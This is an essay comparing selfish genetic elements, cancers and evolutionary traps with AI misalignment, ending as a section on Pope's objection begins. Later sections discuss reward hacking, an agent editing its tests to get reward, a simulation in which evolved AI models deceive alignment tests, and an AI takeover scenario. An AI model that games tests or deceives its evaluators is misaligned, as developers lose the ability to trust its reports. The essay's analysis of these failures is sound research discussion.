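The general theory comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They saw a common pattern in the largest increases in life's complexity. Genes joined into genomes, microbes merged into complex cells, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. Each time, a part could still gain by reproducing at the expense of the rest.

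West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a completed transition. The parts must be able to reproduce only as members of the whole, and there must be so little conflict among them that the whole behaves like a single organism. A honeybee colony meets both conditions. Humans and *Dictyostelium* meet neither. *Dictyostelium* amoebae can live alone for many generations, and cheats evolve among them. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, but their conflict over who becomes a queen fails the second condition. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without the soldiers that defend them.

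The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into "fraternal" ones, which join relatives, and "egalitarian" ones, which join unlike partners. Cells in a body and bees in a colony are relatives, so one can give up reproducing and still have its genes passed on by another. A mitochondrion and a cell nucleus don't carry copies of each other's genes, so both have to keep reproducing. Cancers, cheating microbes and egg-laying workers are therefore failures within fraternal groups, while drivers, transposable elements and male-killing bacteria disrupt egalitarian ones.

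### Four restraints and what they require

Normal meiosis works like a fair lottery, so a gene copy can do better only by helping the parent have more offspring. The lottery stays fair only if no copy can influence the draw or enter it twice. The *t* haplotype influences the draw by disabling sperm, and the P element enters it twice by copying itself to another chromosome. Meiosis itself doesn't protect against either, so something else has to limit the damage.

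High relatedness removes the gain from cheating, since a cell that displaces a genetically identical neighbour leaves no more copies of its genes. Relatedness stays high only if groups start from one cell or very few, exclude outsiders, and pass through another such bottleneck before many mutations build up. West and colleagues report that cells have become permanently dependent on a body only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after dividing, such as animals, plants and fungi. Species whose cells gather from their surroundings, as *Dictyostelium* does, have never evolved this dependence, even when the cells that gather are close relatives. Cancer can arise because a large body goes through a vast number of cell divisions between one fertilized egg and the next, which lets mutations build up before the next bottleneck.

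When parts share their only route into the next generation, each can leave descendants only if the whole does. The RAG genes of the immune system are in this position. But sharing a route does not keep parts in line if they can compete for places on it, as the worm's defective mitochondrial DNA does. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, expect conflict when partners separate and find new ones every generation, because selection then cannot act on the combination.

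Parts with a shared exit are usually described as being "in the same boat". Ågren, Davies and Foster argue in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (2019) that this protects cooperation much less than biologists often assume, because sex and even a little gene transfer between lineages let selfish elements move into other genomes. They argue that its main effect is to make enforcement worthwhile. In one of their models, molecules in a primitive cell can either copy themselves at full speed or copy more slowly and inhibit each other's copying. Sharing a cell was not enough to make the molecules restrain their own copying, but it was enough for mutual inhibition to evolve, and cooperation followed.

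Enforcement, in their definition, is an action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. They write the selfishness that an individual experiences as

$$y(a)=\sum_i \beta_i(a)\,z_i(a)$$

where *a* is its investment in enforcement, *z*<sub>i</sub> is how selfish partner *i* is, and *β*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the individual interacts with that partner. Suppose it has two partners, with selfishness of 0.8 and 0.2, and interacts with them equally. It then experiences 0.5. If it shifts 90% of its interaction to the better partner, the figure falls to 0.26. If it instead forces the worse partner down to 0.2, the figure falls to 0.2. Ågren and colleagues call these methods partner choice and partner manipulation. Suppressors of drivers are manipulation, and so is silencing a transposable element.

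Partner choice can work even when the partners have no shared route into the next generation. The bobtail squid uses light from bacteria to hunt and hide, and each young squid has to collect these bacteria from the sea. It favours bacteria that produce light and harms those that don't. Ågren and colleagues say this eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour, and conclude that partners do not have to be inherited together. West and colleagues judge that the same partnership has enough conflict for cheats to evolve. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, since a partner that usually cooperates may do so only because cheats keep arising and being caught.

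Enforcement requires an enforcer that can affect a cheat and loses less by enforcing than by tolerating the cheat. This is easiest when one side is much more powerful, as with a host and its bacteria, or when a majority can act against a few, as in a bee colony. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) note in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that parts also tend to become simpler after a major transition, which makes them easier to control.

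Engineers are designing selfish elements called gene drives to spread useful traits through wild populations, such as a reduced ability of mosquitoes to carry malaria. In models and experiments, suppressors of these drives arise easily. Ågren and colleagues think a gene drive has the best chance of success if suppressor mutations are somehow constrained or if the drive harms its carriers less than suppression would. The second condition is the same threshold that Scott and West found for distorters.

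### Does relatedness or enforcement come first?

Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement is central because it occurs at every level, from genomes to partnerships between species, while relatedness can explain cooperation only among relatives. In all six of their models, each of a different system, selfishness evolved when enforcement was impossible. When enforcement was possible, it evolved under a wide range of conditions, though it could be rarer or less effective if it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness.

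The models show that enforcement can evolve if members have some means of enforcing, but they don't show that enforcement is central. The sex-ratio chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has gone unsuppressed for a million years, so members do not always have the means. The review can also count only systems where someone has looked for enforcement, as its authors acknowledge.

Comparisons between species are better evidence. Fig trees can drop fruits in which wasps have laid eggs without pollinating the flowers, and in the fig species that do this most readily, more of the wasps carry pollen. Comparing egg-eating across bees and wasps gives a similar result. Failures of control are also informative. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of its retrotransposons, and its genome now contains more DNA from transposable elements than some related species have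 in their entire genomes.

"Enforcement" is a broad term here, which includes eating a nestmate's eggs, choosing a better partner and the self-destruction of a damaged cell. Two other biologists, Engelhardt and Taborsky, accepted the main argument but objected to using the term so broadly and to treating control by helping and control by harming alike. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020), in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful*, saw no merit in either objection. But the breadth matters for the claim that enforcement is central, because the more mechanisms count as enforcement, the easier it is to find enforcement everywhere.

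West and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about origins. They find that how groups formed was decisive, and that active repression of competition played a relatively minor role at many key points. Permanent bodies arose from clones, and insect colonies arose from families whose queen had mated with only one male. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma goes further and argues that neither had any conflict to resolve when it first arose.

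Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this argument for bodies. The first multicellular groups were small clones, so the relatedness between any two cells was 1. For colonies, Bourke separates three decisions that a female faced in a family whose one queen had mated once. The table gives the relatedness values for species in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, such as termites.

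| Decision | What she chooses between | How others are affected | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave | Siblings (1/2) or her own offspring (1/2) | Every worker faces the same choice | No |
| As a larva, become a worker or a queen | A sister's offspring (1/4) or her own (1/2) | Adults are equally related to all the larvae | Yes |
| Give up or keep the ability to replace the queen | Siblings (1/2) or her own offspring (1/2) | If she takes over, other workers exchange siblings (1/2) for nieces and nephews (1/4) | Yes |

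Boomsma's argument covers the decision to help, but a sterile worker caste needed all three decisions to go the same way. The conflict over larvae may rarely have led to open competition, since adults control the food. The conflict over replacing the queen matters only if early workers could mate with outside males and stay in the nest. Boomsma thinks colonies arose only from families where workers could not do both. Bourke doubts this, partly because bumblebee workers still have the organ for storing sperm. The available evidence has not resolved the question.

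*Collective action in the fraternal transitions* gives another reason to doubt that relatedness is enough to keep parts in line. Large colonies and bodies are extremely redundant, with many members able to do the same work. In a colony of tens of thousands, one worker that stops working makes almost no difference to her sisters. The paper argues that this redundancy is hard to explain by the benefits to relatives, and suggests that coercion made it possible.

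Relatedness and enforcement also depend on each other. A cell that destroys itself when its DNA is damaged leaves no descendants, so selection can favour this defence only because the surviving cells carry the same genes. Ågren and colleagues accept that enforcement has to evolve by benefiting the enforcer or its relatives. Bourke points out that, conversely, the first bodies could form without conflict only because their cells already had ways to control transposable elements, drivers and competing mitochondria.

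The evidence therefore supports the view that relatedness came first in the origin of bodies and, less completely, in the origin of colonies. Enforcement then helped to maintain both as they grew, and helped to maintain colonies as queens began to mate with more males. Relatedness could never hold together the partners in genomes and complex cells, and the case that enforcement is central is much stronger there.

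### When a group counts as one agent

Biologists often describe a colony as if it were a single animal trying to reproduce. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when this description is mathematically justified. They modelled the group as an economist's agent, which chooses among strategies to maximize some quantity. The strategies are the forms and behaviours the group could have, and the quantity is its expected reproductive success.

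They then checked six links between this picture and changes in gene frequency. One link is that if every group is doing as well as possible, no new gene variant can spread. Another is that if all groups do equally well but could do better, some new variant can spread when rare. All six hold when group members are genetically identical. Four hold if members differ genetically but have the same expected reproductive success, so that competition inside the group is fully repressed. None is guaranteed if members differ both genetically and in expected reproductive success.

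Full repression of competition within groups can still leave a population with a worse arrangement. In an invented example, animals live in random pairs and share their reproduction equally, so nobody competes within a pair. Pairs of the existing type A leave 1 offspring per member, mixed pairs leave 0.9, and pairs of a new type B leave 1.5. A rare B nearly always has an A for a partner, so it leaves about 0.9 offspring and dies out. B could spread only if it exceeded one seventh of the population. If the two members of each pair were clones, the first B pair would leave 1.5 offspring per member and B would spread at once.

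A group fully counts as one maximizing agent only if it is clonal, and partly counts if internal competition is fully repressed. No real group meets either condition perfectly. Gardner and Grafen still think it is useful to describe a group this way when selection within it is negligible, and they suggest honeybee colonies as a candidate. They add that the same theory for single organisms assumes unbiased inheritance. The *t* haplotype biases inheritance, so a mouse that carries it is not strictly a maximizing agent either.

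The result also rules out explaining policing by its benefit to the colony as an agent, because the colony is not an agent until something like policing has removed the competition within it. Gardner and Grafen instead explain egg-eating by its advantage to each worker's own genes, as the relatedness calculation for honeybees does.

Their model had no separate classes of queens and workers. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) gave each colony one queen and sterile workers, and all six links still held. If workers' genes affect how the colony behaves, the queen must be related to the workers, because otherwise a useful variant in a worker cannot reach the next generation. Any relatedness above zero is enough, which helps to explain how queens could evolve to mate with several males once colonies had sterile workers.

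All six links fail again if workers lay eggs or a colony has several queens. The only species known to have a single queen that produces all the offspring are some stingless bees and ants. The honeybee is formally excluded because a few males are workers' sons. In practice, such a small amount of worker reproduction should rarely matter, though the theory doesn't set a limit.

### Where the cases differ

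Selection does less to limit the harm a part causes if the part can outlive the whole. An ordinary cancer dies with its host, but the dog and devil cancers and the Cape honeybee clone can outlive theirs. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* treats the two transmissible cancers as populations that evolve in their own right. Drivers and the P element die with an animal unless they have reached its offspring, but so many animals carry them that one death makes little difference. A mitochondrial deletion has fewer chances to survive because it disappears if its female line does.

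Those that restrain cheaters also differ in what they gain from it. A squid with better bacteria has a brighter light, and the *Myxococcus* strains that evolved to suppress a cheater left more spores themselves. A gene that suppresses a driver on a different chromosome gains only indirectly, and often only slightly. Female mice that mate with several males restrain the *t* haplotype, apparently as a side effect. Such a restraint can weaken for unrelated reasons, as this one does when mice are scarce.

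The number of failures that came before each defence varies greatly. Ågren and colleagues report that American flies evolved silencing of the P element in less than 40 years, but those flies already had a system for silencing transposable elements. *Myxococcus* cooperators took at most 20 cycles to gain an advantage over their cheater. The butterflies went at least 800 generations without a suppressor, and animals' defences against cancer evolved through the deaths of all the animals that cancer killed before they could breed.

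Selection among wholes can build a defence only if some wholes fail while others survive and reproduce. Where cheats ruined every group at once, as in some of the laboratory *Myxococcus* populations, no group was left for selection to favour. Bourke notes that lineages destroyed by internal conflict would be missing from the species alive today. The table at the start of this section mostly lists survivors, so it probably makes restraint look more reliable than it has been.

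## Which level of selection stands for the AI developer

People who call the *t* haplotype a cheat are judging it by the interests of the mouse. Compared with other copies of chromosome 17, it has been very successful, since a male carrier passes it to about 90% of his pups. This matters for comparisons with AI because they need a principal, the party whose aims a part should serve. In AI training the principal is normally the developer, but in biology whoever makes the comparison has to pick one, and that choice can determine whether the same case counts as a failure or a success.

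### One driver and three principals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male mouse would have 10 surviving pups if inheritance were fair, so that each version of a gene would be passed on to 5. A driver raises its share of his pups from 50% to 90%, but he has only 8. The driver then passes on 7.2 copies, the rival version on the matching chromosome passes on 0.8, and a gene on any other chromosome passes on 4.

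The driver serves its principal perfectly if the principal is its own gene variant, because it leaves 44% more copies, but it is a defector if the principal is the male mouse carrying it, because he has fewer pups and nearly all his other genes leave fewer copies.

If the principal is the species, the harm to it depends on the driver. The *t* haplotype kills many embryos but does not endanger house mice as a species. A driver on a sex chromosome can do much more harm. *Evolving to Extinction*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes one on the male sex chromosome that gives its carriers only sons, all of which carry it.

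Suppose a population has 1,000 females and 1,000 males, and 10 of the males have the driver. Every female has two surviving offspring, whoever the father is, and ordinary males have as many daughters as sons.

| Generation | Females | Males with the driver | Driver's share of males |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 4 | 863 | 139 | 14% |
| 7 | 341 | 441 | 56% |
| 9 | 41 | 214 | 84% |
| 11 | Fewer than 1 | 12 | 95% |

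A carrier has as many offspring as any other male, so counting his offspring would not reveal the problem. The driver's share rises every generation until the females run out, but the number of copies peaks in generation 7 and then collapses with the population. Even if the gene variant is the principal, the verdict depends on whether success means a larger share or more copies.

Whether cancer counts as a success also depends on the level of selection. Selection among cells strongly favours a tumour cell's clone until the body dies, but the cancer is disastrous for the animal. It usually matters little for the species, although the Tasmanian devil's transmissible cancers are an exception.

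A honeybee worker that lays an egg helps spread her own genes but hinders the spread of the queen's. If she eats another worker's egg, she helps spread both. In species whose queens mate only once, a worker that eats another worker's egg still helps spread the queen's genes but may hinder the spread of her own.

### What it means for genes to conflict

The mouse in the first example contains genes that gain from the driver and genes that lose from it. Gardner and Úbeda (2017) give a general account of such disagreements in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*. They imagine giving one gene at a time full control over some trait of the animal, and ask what a change in the trait would do for that gene's inclusive fitness. For gene *a*, the change is worth

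$$\Delta H_a=\sum_j \Delta\alpha_{aj}\,r_{aj}$$

Here Δ*α*<sub>aj</sub> is the expected effect on the reproductive success of individual *j*, who may be the carrier or another animal the carrier affects, and *r*<sub>aj</sub> is the gene's relatedness to that individual. Two genes conflict over the change if the sum is positive for one and negative for the other. Gardner and Úbeda describe genes as agents with agendas, but they say that DNA has no literal agenda. The genes that accumulate in a population only appear to strive for inclusive fitness.

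Genes in one body can differ in where they came from, where they are going and what kind of body they are likely to be in. Gardner and Úbeda illustrate each difference with a male's X chromosome and his autosomes. The table shows the ratio of cost to benefit below which selection on each kind of gene favours a behaviour.

| Source of conflict | Behaviour | Autosomal gene | X-linked gene |
|---|---|---|---|
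| Origin | Helping siblings that share only his mother | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Destination | Caring for his daughters | 0.5 | 1 |
| Situation | Growing an ornament that attracts mates, useful only to males | 0.5 | 0.33 |

A male always gets his X from his mother and passes it to all his daughters, while an autosomal gene has a 50% chance of coming from his mother and a 50% chance of going to each daughter. Two thirds of all X chromosomes are in females, so an X-linked gene is less likely than an autosomal one to benefit from an ornament that helps only males. The two kinds of gene conflict only when the helper's loss, as a fraction of the siblings' gain, falls between the two figures in a row. If the helper loses a tenth of what those siblings gain, selection on both kinds of gene favours helping.

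Meiotic drive is a conflict over destination, because the driver has a better chance than its rival of reaching each offspring.

Conflict between genes does not have to harm the animal. An autosomal gene inherited from the mother has a relatedness of 0.5 to these same siblings, and one inherited from the father has a relatedness of 0. The average is 0.25, which is the animal's own relatedness to them, so a compromise halfway between the two genes would be best for the animal. Conflict harms the animal when one side wins outright or both sides escalate.

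Gardner and Úbeda use "gene" to mean a single physical piece of DNA, while Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" is all the copies of a variant taken together. A piece of DNA that helps copies of itself in other bodies can be altruistic in the first sense, but the same help is selfish in Dawkins's sense. "The gene is the principal" could therefore mean that the principal is one piece of DNA or that it is all the copies of a variant.

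### Genes as principals and brains as agents

Some writers on AI treat an animal's genes as a single principal and its brain as their agent. An evolutionary psychologist has proposed that genes relate to the brains they build in the same way that people will relate to superintelligent AI. DNA is slow and cannot perceive anything, while the brain is fast and capable, but if the brain pursues the wrong things, the genes die with it.

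A 1991 simulation by the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman shows how this could work. Their simulated creatures lived among carnivores, food and obstacles. Each had a small neural network that chose its actions and learned from the output of a second network, which rated how well the creature was doing. The environment supplied no reward, so a creature with a bad rating network could get steadily better at running towards carnivores. Genes fixed the rating network for life, and only selection over generations improved it.

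This setup resembles AI training more closely than most of the biological cases do, because it separates the reward from the system that learns from it. The proposal cautions that although living animals mostly pursue what helps their genes, they descend from the few successes among an immense number of failures over 540 million years, and AI developers cannot risk failing that often. It also predicts that no single master reward will work, since animals have separate systems for food, mates and predators.

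A related proposal extends the chain from genes to people to AI. The risk, on this view, is that developers who don't know where their own drives come from will build their genes' aims into their machines. That would require people to share those aims, but they mostly don't, which is why the human example is famous.

Both proposals treat "the genes" as a single party. This works for most of the genome most of the time, because fair inheritance gives ordinary autosomal genes much the same interests. But it leaves out the driver, which is in the same genome and gains at the other genes' expense. In practice, making "the genes" the principal means choosing the interests of the majority of genes, and therefore those of the animal.

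### Counting people or counting shares

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell takes the species as the principal and reaches an optimistic conclusion. Cannell treats evolution as an optimizer that scores a species by roughly the number of copies of its defining genes. Humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. On this view, childless couples are irrelevant, because many individuals in every species leave no offspring, and selection works through such failures.

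Cannell uses extinction as the test of failure. If intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, there should be ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that stopped breeding, and nobody has found any. In the analogy to AI, humans' success as a species would correspond to a future that is enormously good for people.

The commenter TekhneMakre replied that selection favours gene variants for increasing their relative frequency, not for having many copies, and that people plainly pass up chances to make their own variants more common relative to others. A thought experiment in the same thread illustrates the point with two genes.

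- Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less.
- Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

For example, gene A might give its carriers 5% more offspring than other members of the species, but lower everyone's reproduction by 20% once the whole species has it. The 20% loss falls on carriers and non-carriers alike, so carriers keep their 5% lead, and A spreads from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. Once everyone has A, each individual leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. Gene B, with the effects reversed, would raise that figure to 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 if everyone had it, but it disappears because its carriers leave fewer offspring than non-carriers.

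The result holds only if the shared effect is the same for everyone. B could spread if its carriers lived mostly among other carriers, just as cooperators can spread when groups differ enough in composition.

Cannell answered that A might be so successful that it harmed itself, and that selection on larger units would then protect against it. TekhneMakre did not deny that species compete, but thought nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the gene pool. In that case, declaring after an extreme outcome that the search had been for that outcome all along would make misalignment impossible by definition.

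Both sides appealed to gene drives. A commenter sympathetic to Cannell used them to argue against measuring evolutionary success by relative frequency. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to all the survivors would get a perfect score, the commenter argued, though everyone would call that an evolutionary failure. The other side accepted the example but replied that drives do have very high fitness as genes, and that evolution has no standard by which extinction counts as failure.

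The second reading fits the biology better. The defences against transposons and retroviruses that Cannell cites as signs of protection at a larger scale can spread within a species, as suppressors of drivers do, without any selection between species.

The two measures also suit different purposes. The shares of all the variants of a human gene always add up to 100%, so relative frequency can be used to compare one variant, or one person's genes, with the rest, but not to judge whether humanity as a whole has done well. Cannell's count can be used to judge a species, but it is little evidence of what any of its members are pursuing. TekhneMakre made a similar point in a later dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), arguing that people developed technology for their own reasons and that their numbers grew because technology is useful for almost anything. People's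 choices, such as most men's lack of interest in donating sperm, are better evidence of what they want.

Cannell replied that it makes no difference to evolution whether someone fails to reproduce by choice or by dying young. That is true of selection, but the argument from human evolution is about what people came to want.

### Developers have aims and natural selection has none

The dialogue changed TekhneMakre's mind about the word "misaligned". Evolution does push populations in a direction, which Cannell was willing to call a utility function, but that direction is not a judgment about which long-run futures are good. TekhneMakre therefore proposed two terms. A system is selection-misaligned if a process selected it for one thing and it tries to achieve another. It is values-misaligned if an agent made it and it tramples that agent's goals. People can be selection-misaligned with evolution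 but not values-misaligned with it, because evolution is not an agent.

An AI system can be misaligned with what training selects for (selection-misaligned), with what its developers want, or with both. An agent that wants only reward, and edits its tests to get it, pursues what training selected for but defeats what its developers wanted. Conversely, a system trained on a faulty score might happen to care about what its developers intended, in which case being selection-misaligned would not make it any worse.

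AI developers therefore have aims and also choose the score used for selection, two roles that are never combined in nature. TekhneMakre separates these roles when describing AI research. Day to day, developers keep the changes that produce something impressive or useful and patch whatever goes noticeably wrong. If they could continue forever, they might eventually achieve their real aims, but the process could produce a very capable system long before then.

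Developers can also test a system, examine its internal workings to some extent, change the score, restart training or decide not to release the result. Natural selection has no foresight. It produced a drive for sweet food that causes trouble now that there are shops, and it can correct that drive only over generations, if people with a stronger drive leave fewer children.

One remedy is to give the story a principal. Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that evolution is not a great analogy for AI development and offers a fictional replacement. As *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* summarizes it, an intelligent designer called "Ev" sets up humanity's starting conditions and is then absent for 100,000 years. Ev can have intentions, so it makes sense to ask whether people went against those intentions. The story also makes explicit how long the designer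 is away, an assumption that is hidden in the evolutionary version. This matters because a developer who checks on a system every hour is in a very different position from Ev.

Cannell prefers to compare genetic evolution with the whole technology industry, in which engineers combine ideas from many earlier experiments. Humanity is then the principal, and the agent is a population of AI systems whose individual faults may average out. Cannell accepts that this comparison breaks down if a single system suddenly takes over. Cannell likens that case to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness.

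### Which AI failures the cases resemble

When matching a biological case with an AI failure, it helps to distinguish the principal's aim from the score, which is what selection rewarded.

| Principal | Score | Example | Closest AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | Copies of a gene variant passed on | *t* haplotype | Reward hacking, in part |
| A person's genes taken together | Inclusive fitness | Contraception | Goal misgeneralization |
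| The driver's gene variant | Copies of that variant passed on | *t* haplotype | None, since it succeeds |
| The species | Relative frequency of variants within it | Driver that produces only sons | Neither |

Reward hacking requires a part that scores well while the principal loses. The *t* haplotype fits this description if the principal is the mouse, as do cancer cells if it is the body and egg-laying workers if it is the colony. The match is only partial, because a developer chooses a score in the hope that it will track something valuable, whereas mice did not choose to reward chromosomes for reaching more than half of their pups.

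Selection on test results is a closer match. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models a population of AI systems that pass on training data, design features and fine-tuning objectives, and that survive according to how well they do on alignment tests. Most of the simulated strategies ended in deceptive models with high scores and little true value. Combining better evaluators with tests that kept changing prevented this without greatly lowering the population's final fitness, but no single countermeasure did. Here the principal wants true value and the score is the test result, so the deceptive models are doing what selection favoured.

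A behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if it lowers the score used for selection, as contraception does. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likens the human case to a classifier that learns to call white animals dogs, a rule that worked on its training pictures. A driving gene, a cancer or an egg-laying worker bee does not go wrong in this way as long as selection at its own level still favours what it does. A cancer cell that kills its host is still ignoring the body's controls, which is how its ancestors multiplied.

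If the species is the principal, neither label fits. Selection within the species never rewarded the species' survival, so a driver that destroys the species has not exploited a badly chosen measure of survival, nor has it learned a goal that first matched such a measure and later diverged from it. The nearest AI problem is competition in which each company gains by taking a step that leaves all of them worse off, as in Hendrycks's example of the law-breaking agents. That problem is between developers, and it could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its developer wanted.

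### What a rule for choosing the principal would contain

A rule would have to specify the principal and its aim before anyone looks at how the case turned out. Otherwise writers can choose whichever level supports what they already expect, such as the species if they think AI will go well or the individual if they expect trouble.

It would then have to state separately what selection rewarded and among which units. Lo and Zhao do this in their model of competing AI lineages, where humanity is the party to be served and selection rewards a lineage's long-run growth. They can therefore work out when rewarding that growth serves humanity.

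The score also needs an exact definition. Another commenter in Cannell's thread observed that the history of life so far is what one would expect from a process that rewards only copies of literal DNA molecules. It fits equally well with a process that also counts DNA in accurate simulations, or one that counts any format that does the same job. If people one day upload their minds to computers, the first process will have failed completely, while the last may have succeeded enormously.

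Whether evolution failed also depends on the threshold for failure and the date of the judgment. Cannell judges by the record to date and counts anything well short of extinction as success. In the thread, one critic guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of what was possible by evolution's standard and called that a failure, while Cannell thought 1% of an enormous maximum could still be a success. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares, applies the stricter standard to AI. People give some weight to having descendants but often trade it off against other things. Soares argues that a future run by an AI system that cared about goodness only as much as people care about having descendants would not be particularly good.

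Finally, the rule would have to specify what the principal could see and change, and apply to every case in the same way. Someone who treats an individual's reproductive success as the principal's aim may count both contraception and the *t* haplotype as failures. But under the same rule, they would also have to record that selection works against contraception and has favoured the *t* haplotype for more than a million years.

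## How much the biological cases add to the evidence about learned goals

Most of the biological cases support the claim that when parts of a whole reproduce at different rates, selection can favour parts that exploit the whole. The argument from human evolution needs a different claim, that a system shaped by a score may end up pursuing something other than that score.

Drivers, transposable elements, cancers, cheating amoebae and egg-laying bees are good evidence that parts can exploit the whole they belong to. Such parts have arisen many times, and researchers have watched them arise in microbes. But these parts do what selection at their own level rewards, so they are not examples of a system diverging from what it is scored on.

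We can test whether a case supports a claim by imagining that the claim is false and asking whether we would still expect to see the case. Suppose that anything shaped by a score always ended up pursuing that score. House mice could still carry the *t* haplotype, and dogs could still catch cancer from each other. But people would presumably want to spread their genes, and they would use contraception much less. So contraception is evidence that something shaped by a score can end up pursuing something else, and the *t* haplotype is not, however many more drivers biologists discover. If anything, drivers are slight evidence against that claim, and only slight because a chromosome has no goals.

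### Animals misled by new cues

Like humans, other animals have evolved behaviours that now sometimes work against their fitness. In an evolutionary trap, an animal relies on a cue that used to lead to good results but has become misleading because its surroundings changed. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia look for females that are large, brown, shiny and dimpled, and they have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles that have all of these features. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is normally the sea but may now be a row of hotels. Mayflies recognise water by the polarised light it reflects, and some lay their eggs on asphalt, which reflects light in a similar way.

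These cases resemble the agent in the maze that learned to go to red objects instead of doors. The beetle finds and mounts the bottle competently, but gets no offspring from it. Selection never favored mating with glass and would tend to remove the habit if bottles stayed around long enough. Traps are therefore much closer to goal misgeneralization than drivers or cancers. They also occur in distantly related animals, so they do not all depend on the history of one species.

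But the beetle has made a mistake about what the object is, and better eyesight or more intelligence might correct it. A couple using contraception know that sex can lead to children and that the pill prevents pregnancy, and learning more about evolution is unlikely to change their minds. People who worry about learned goals mostly have a case like the couple's in mind, where a capable system understands what its designers wanted but doesn't pursue it. Traps like the beetle's are better evidence that selected behaviour can fail on unfamiliar inputs, which is already well known for neural networks.

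Traps also don't show how often such failures happen, because a beetle that ignores a bottle is less memorable than one that lands on it and is unlikely to get into a textbook. Many species live well in cities, among things their ancestors never encountered.

### Eight cases may be worth little more than one

Suppose someone disagrees with all this and thinks that eight of the biological cases each double the odds that AI systems will learn unintended goals. If the cases are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256. A person who started at 10% would end up at 97%.

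The cases are not independent, though. Statisticians have a standard correction for averaging measurements that tend to err together. If every pair of *n* measurements has correlation *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Eight cases with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent cases. They raise the odds by a factor of about 2.6, which moves the person who started at 10% to 22%.

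| Correlation between cases | Independent cases that eight are worth | Increase in the odds | Limit with any number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 256 times | None |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 26 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 6 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |

The table is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation and the formula is for averages rather than for arguments about AI. But the last column shows why finding more examples may not help. At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand cases would provide hardly more evidence than eight.

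Shared ancestry is one source of correlation. Related species often share a trait because they inherited it from the same ancestor, so counting each species separately exaggerates the evidence. Dujon and colleagues allow for this in their cancer models by using an evolutionary tree to specify how similar they expect related species to be. By the same reasoning, the *t* haplotype should count once, even though it occurs in four subspecies of mice. Male-sterility genes in plants seem to have arisen independently many times, so they can count for more.

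The same data can also appear twice. The dataset of 102 mammal species that Dujon and colleagues reanalysed includes the animals from the older set of 37, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it looked. Contraception, junk food and pornography, which writers on AI cite as three failures of evolution, overlap in a similar way because all three concern the same species and the same kind of brain.

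The bigger problem is that every biological case comes from natural selection, and choosing distantly related species doesn't change that. If gradient descent differs from natural selection in a way that matters for goals, the evidence from mice, bees and beetles is all weaker. Only evidence from outside biology can show whether there is such a difference.

### Failures that left no descendants

The cases available for study are also a biased sample, because lineages destroyed by internal conflict are missing from it. In a hypothetical group of 100 lineages, 50 control conflict among their parts, and all of them survive. The other 50 fail to control it, and only 5 survive. A biologist would find 5 failures among the 55 survivors and might conclude that control fails 9% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

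To correct for this, biologists need to know how often failed lineages survive compared with the others. If they observe failure in 9% of lineages, the true rate is also 9% if failed lineages survive as often as the others, about 50% if they survive a tenth as often, and about 91% if they survive a hundredth as often. Biologists usually can't find this out for lineages that died out long ago.

A second bias, in the opposite direction, makes failures look more common than they are, because biologists notice active drivers and striking traps more easily than conflicts that were quickly settled. The sizes of both biases are unknown, so the biological record does not provide a base rate of failure, even for organisms.

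AI developers could largely avoid this problem by recording every training run, including those they abandon. Public tests of released models only partly avoid it, because they exclude models that developers discarded for behaving badly.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that even the human case provides no useful evidence about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system suddenly becomes much more generally capable and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope thinks a peculiarity of evolution explains both this growth and the gap between human goals and genetic fitness.

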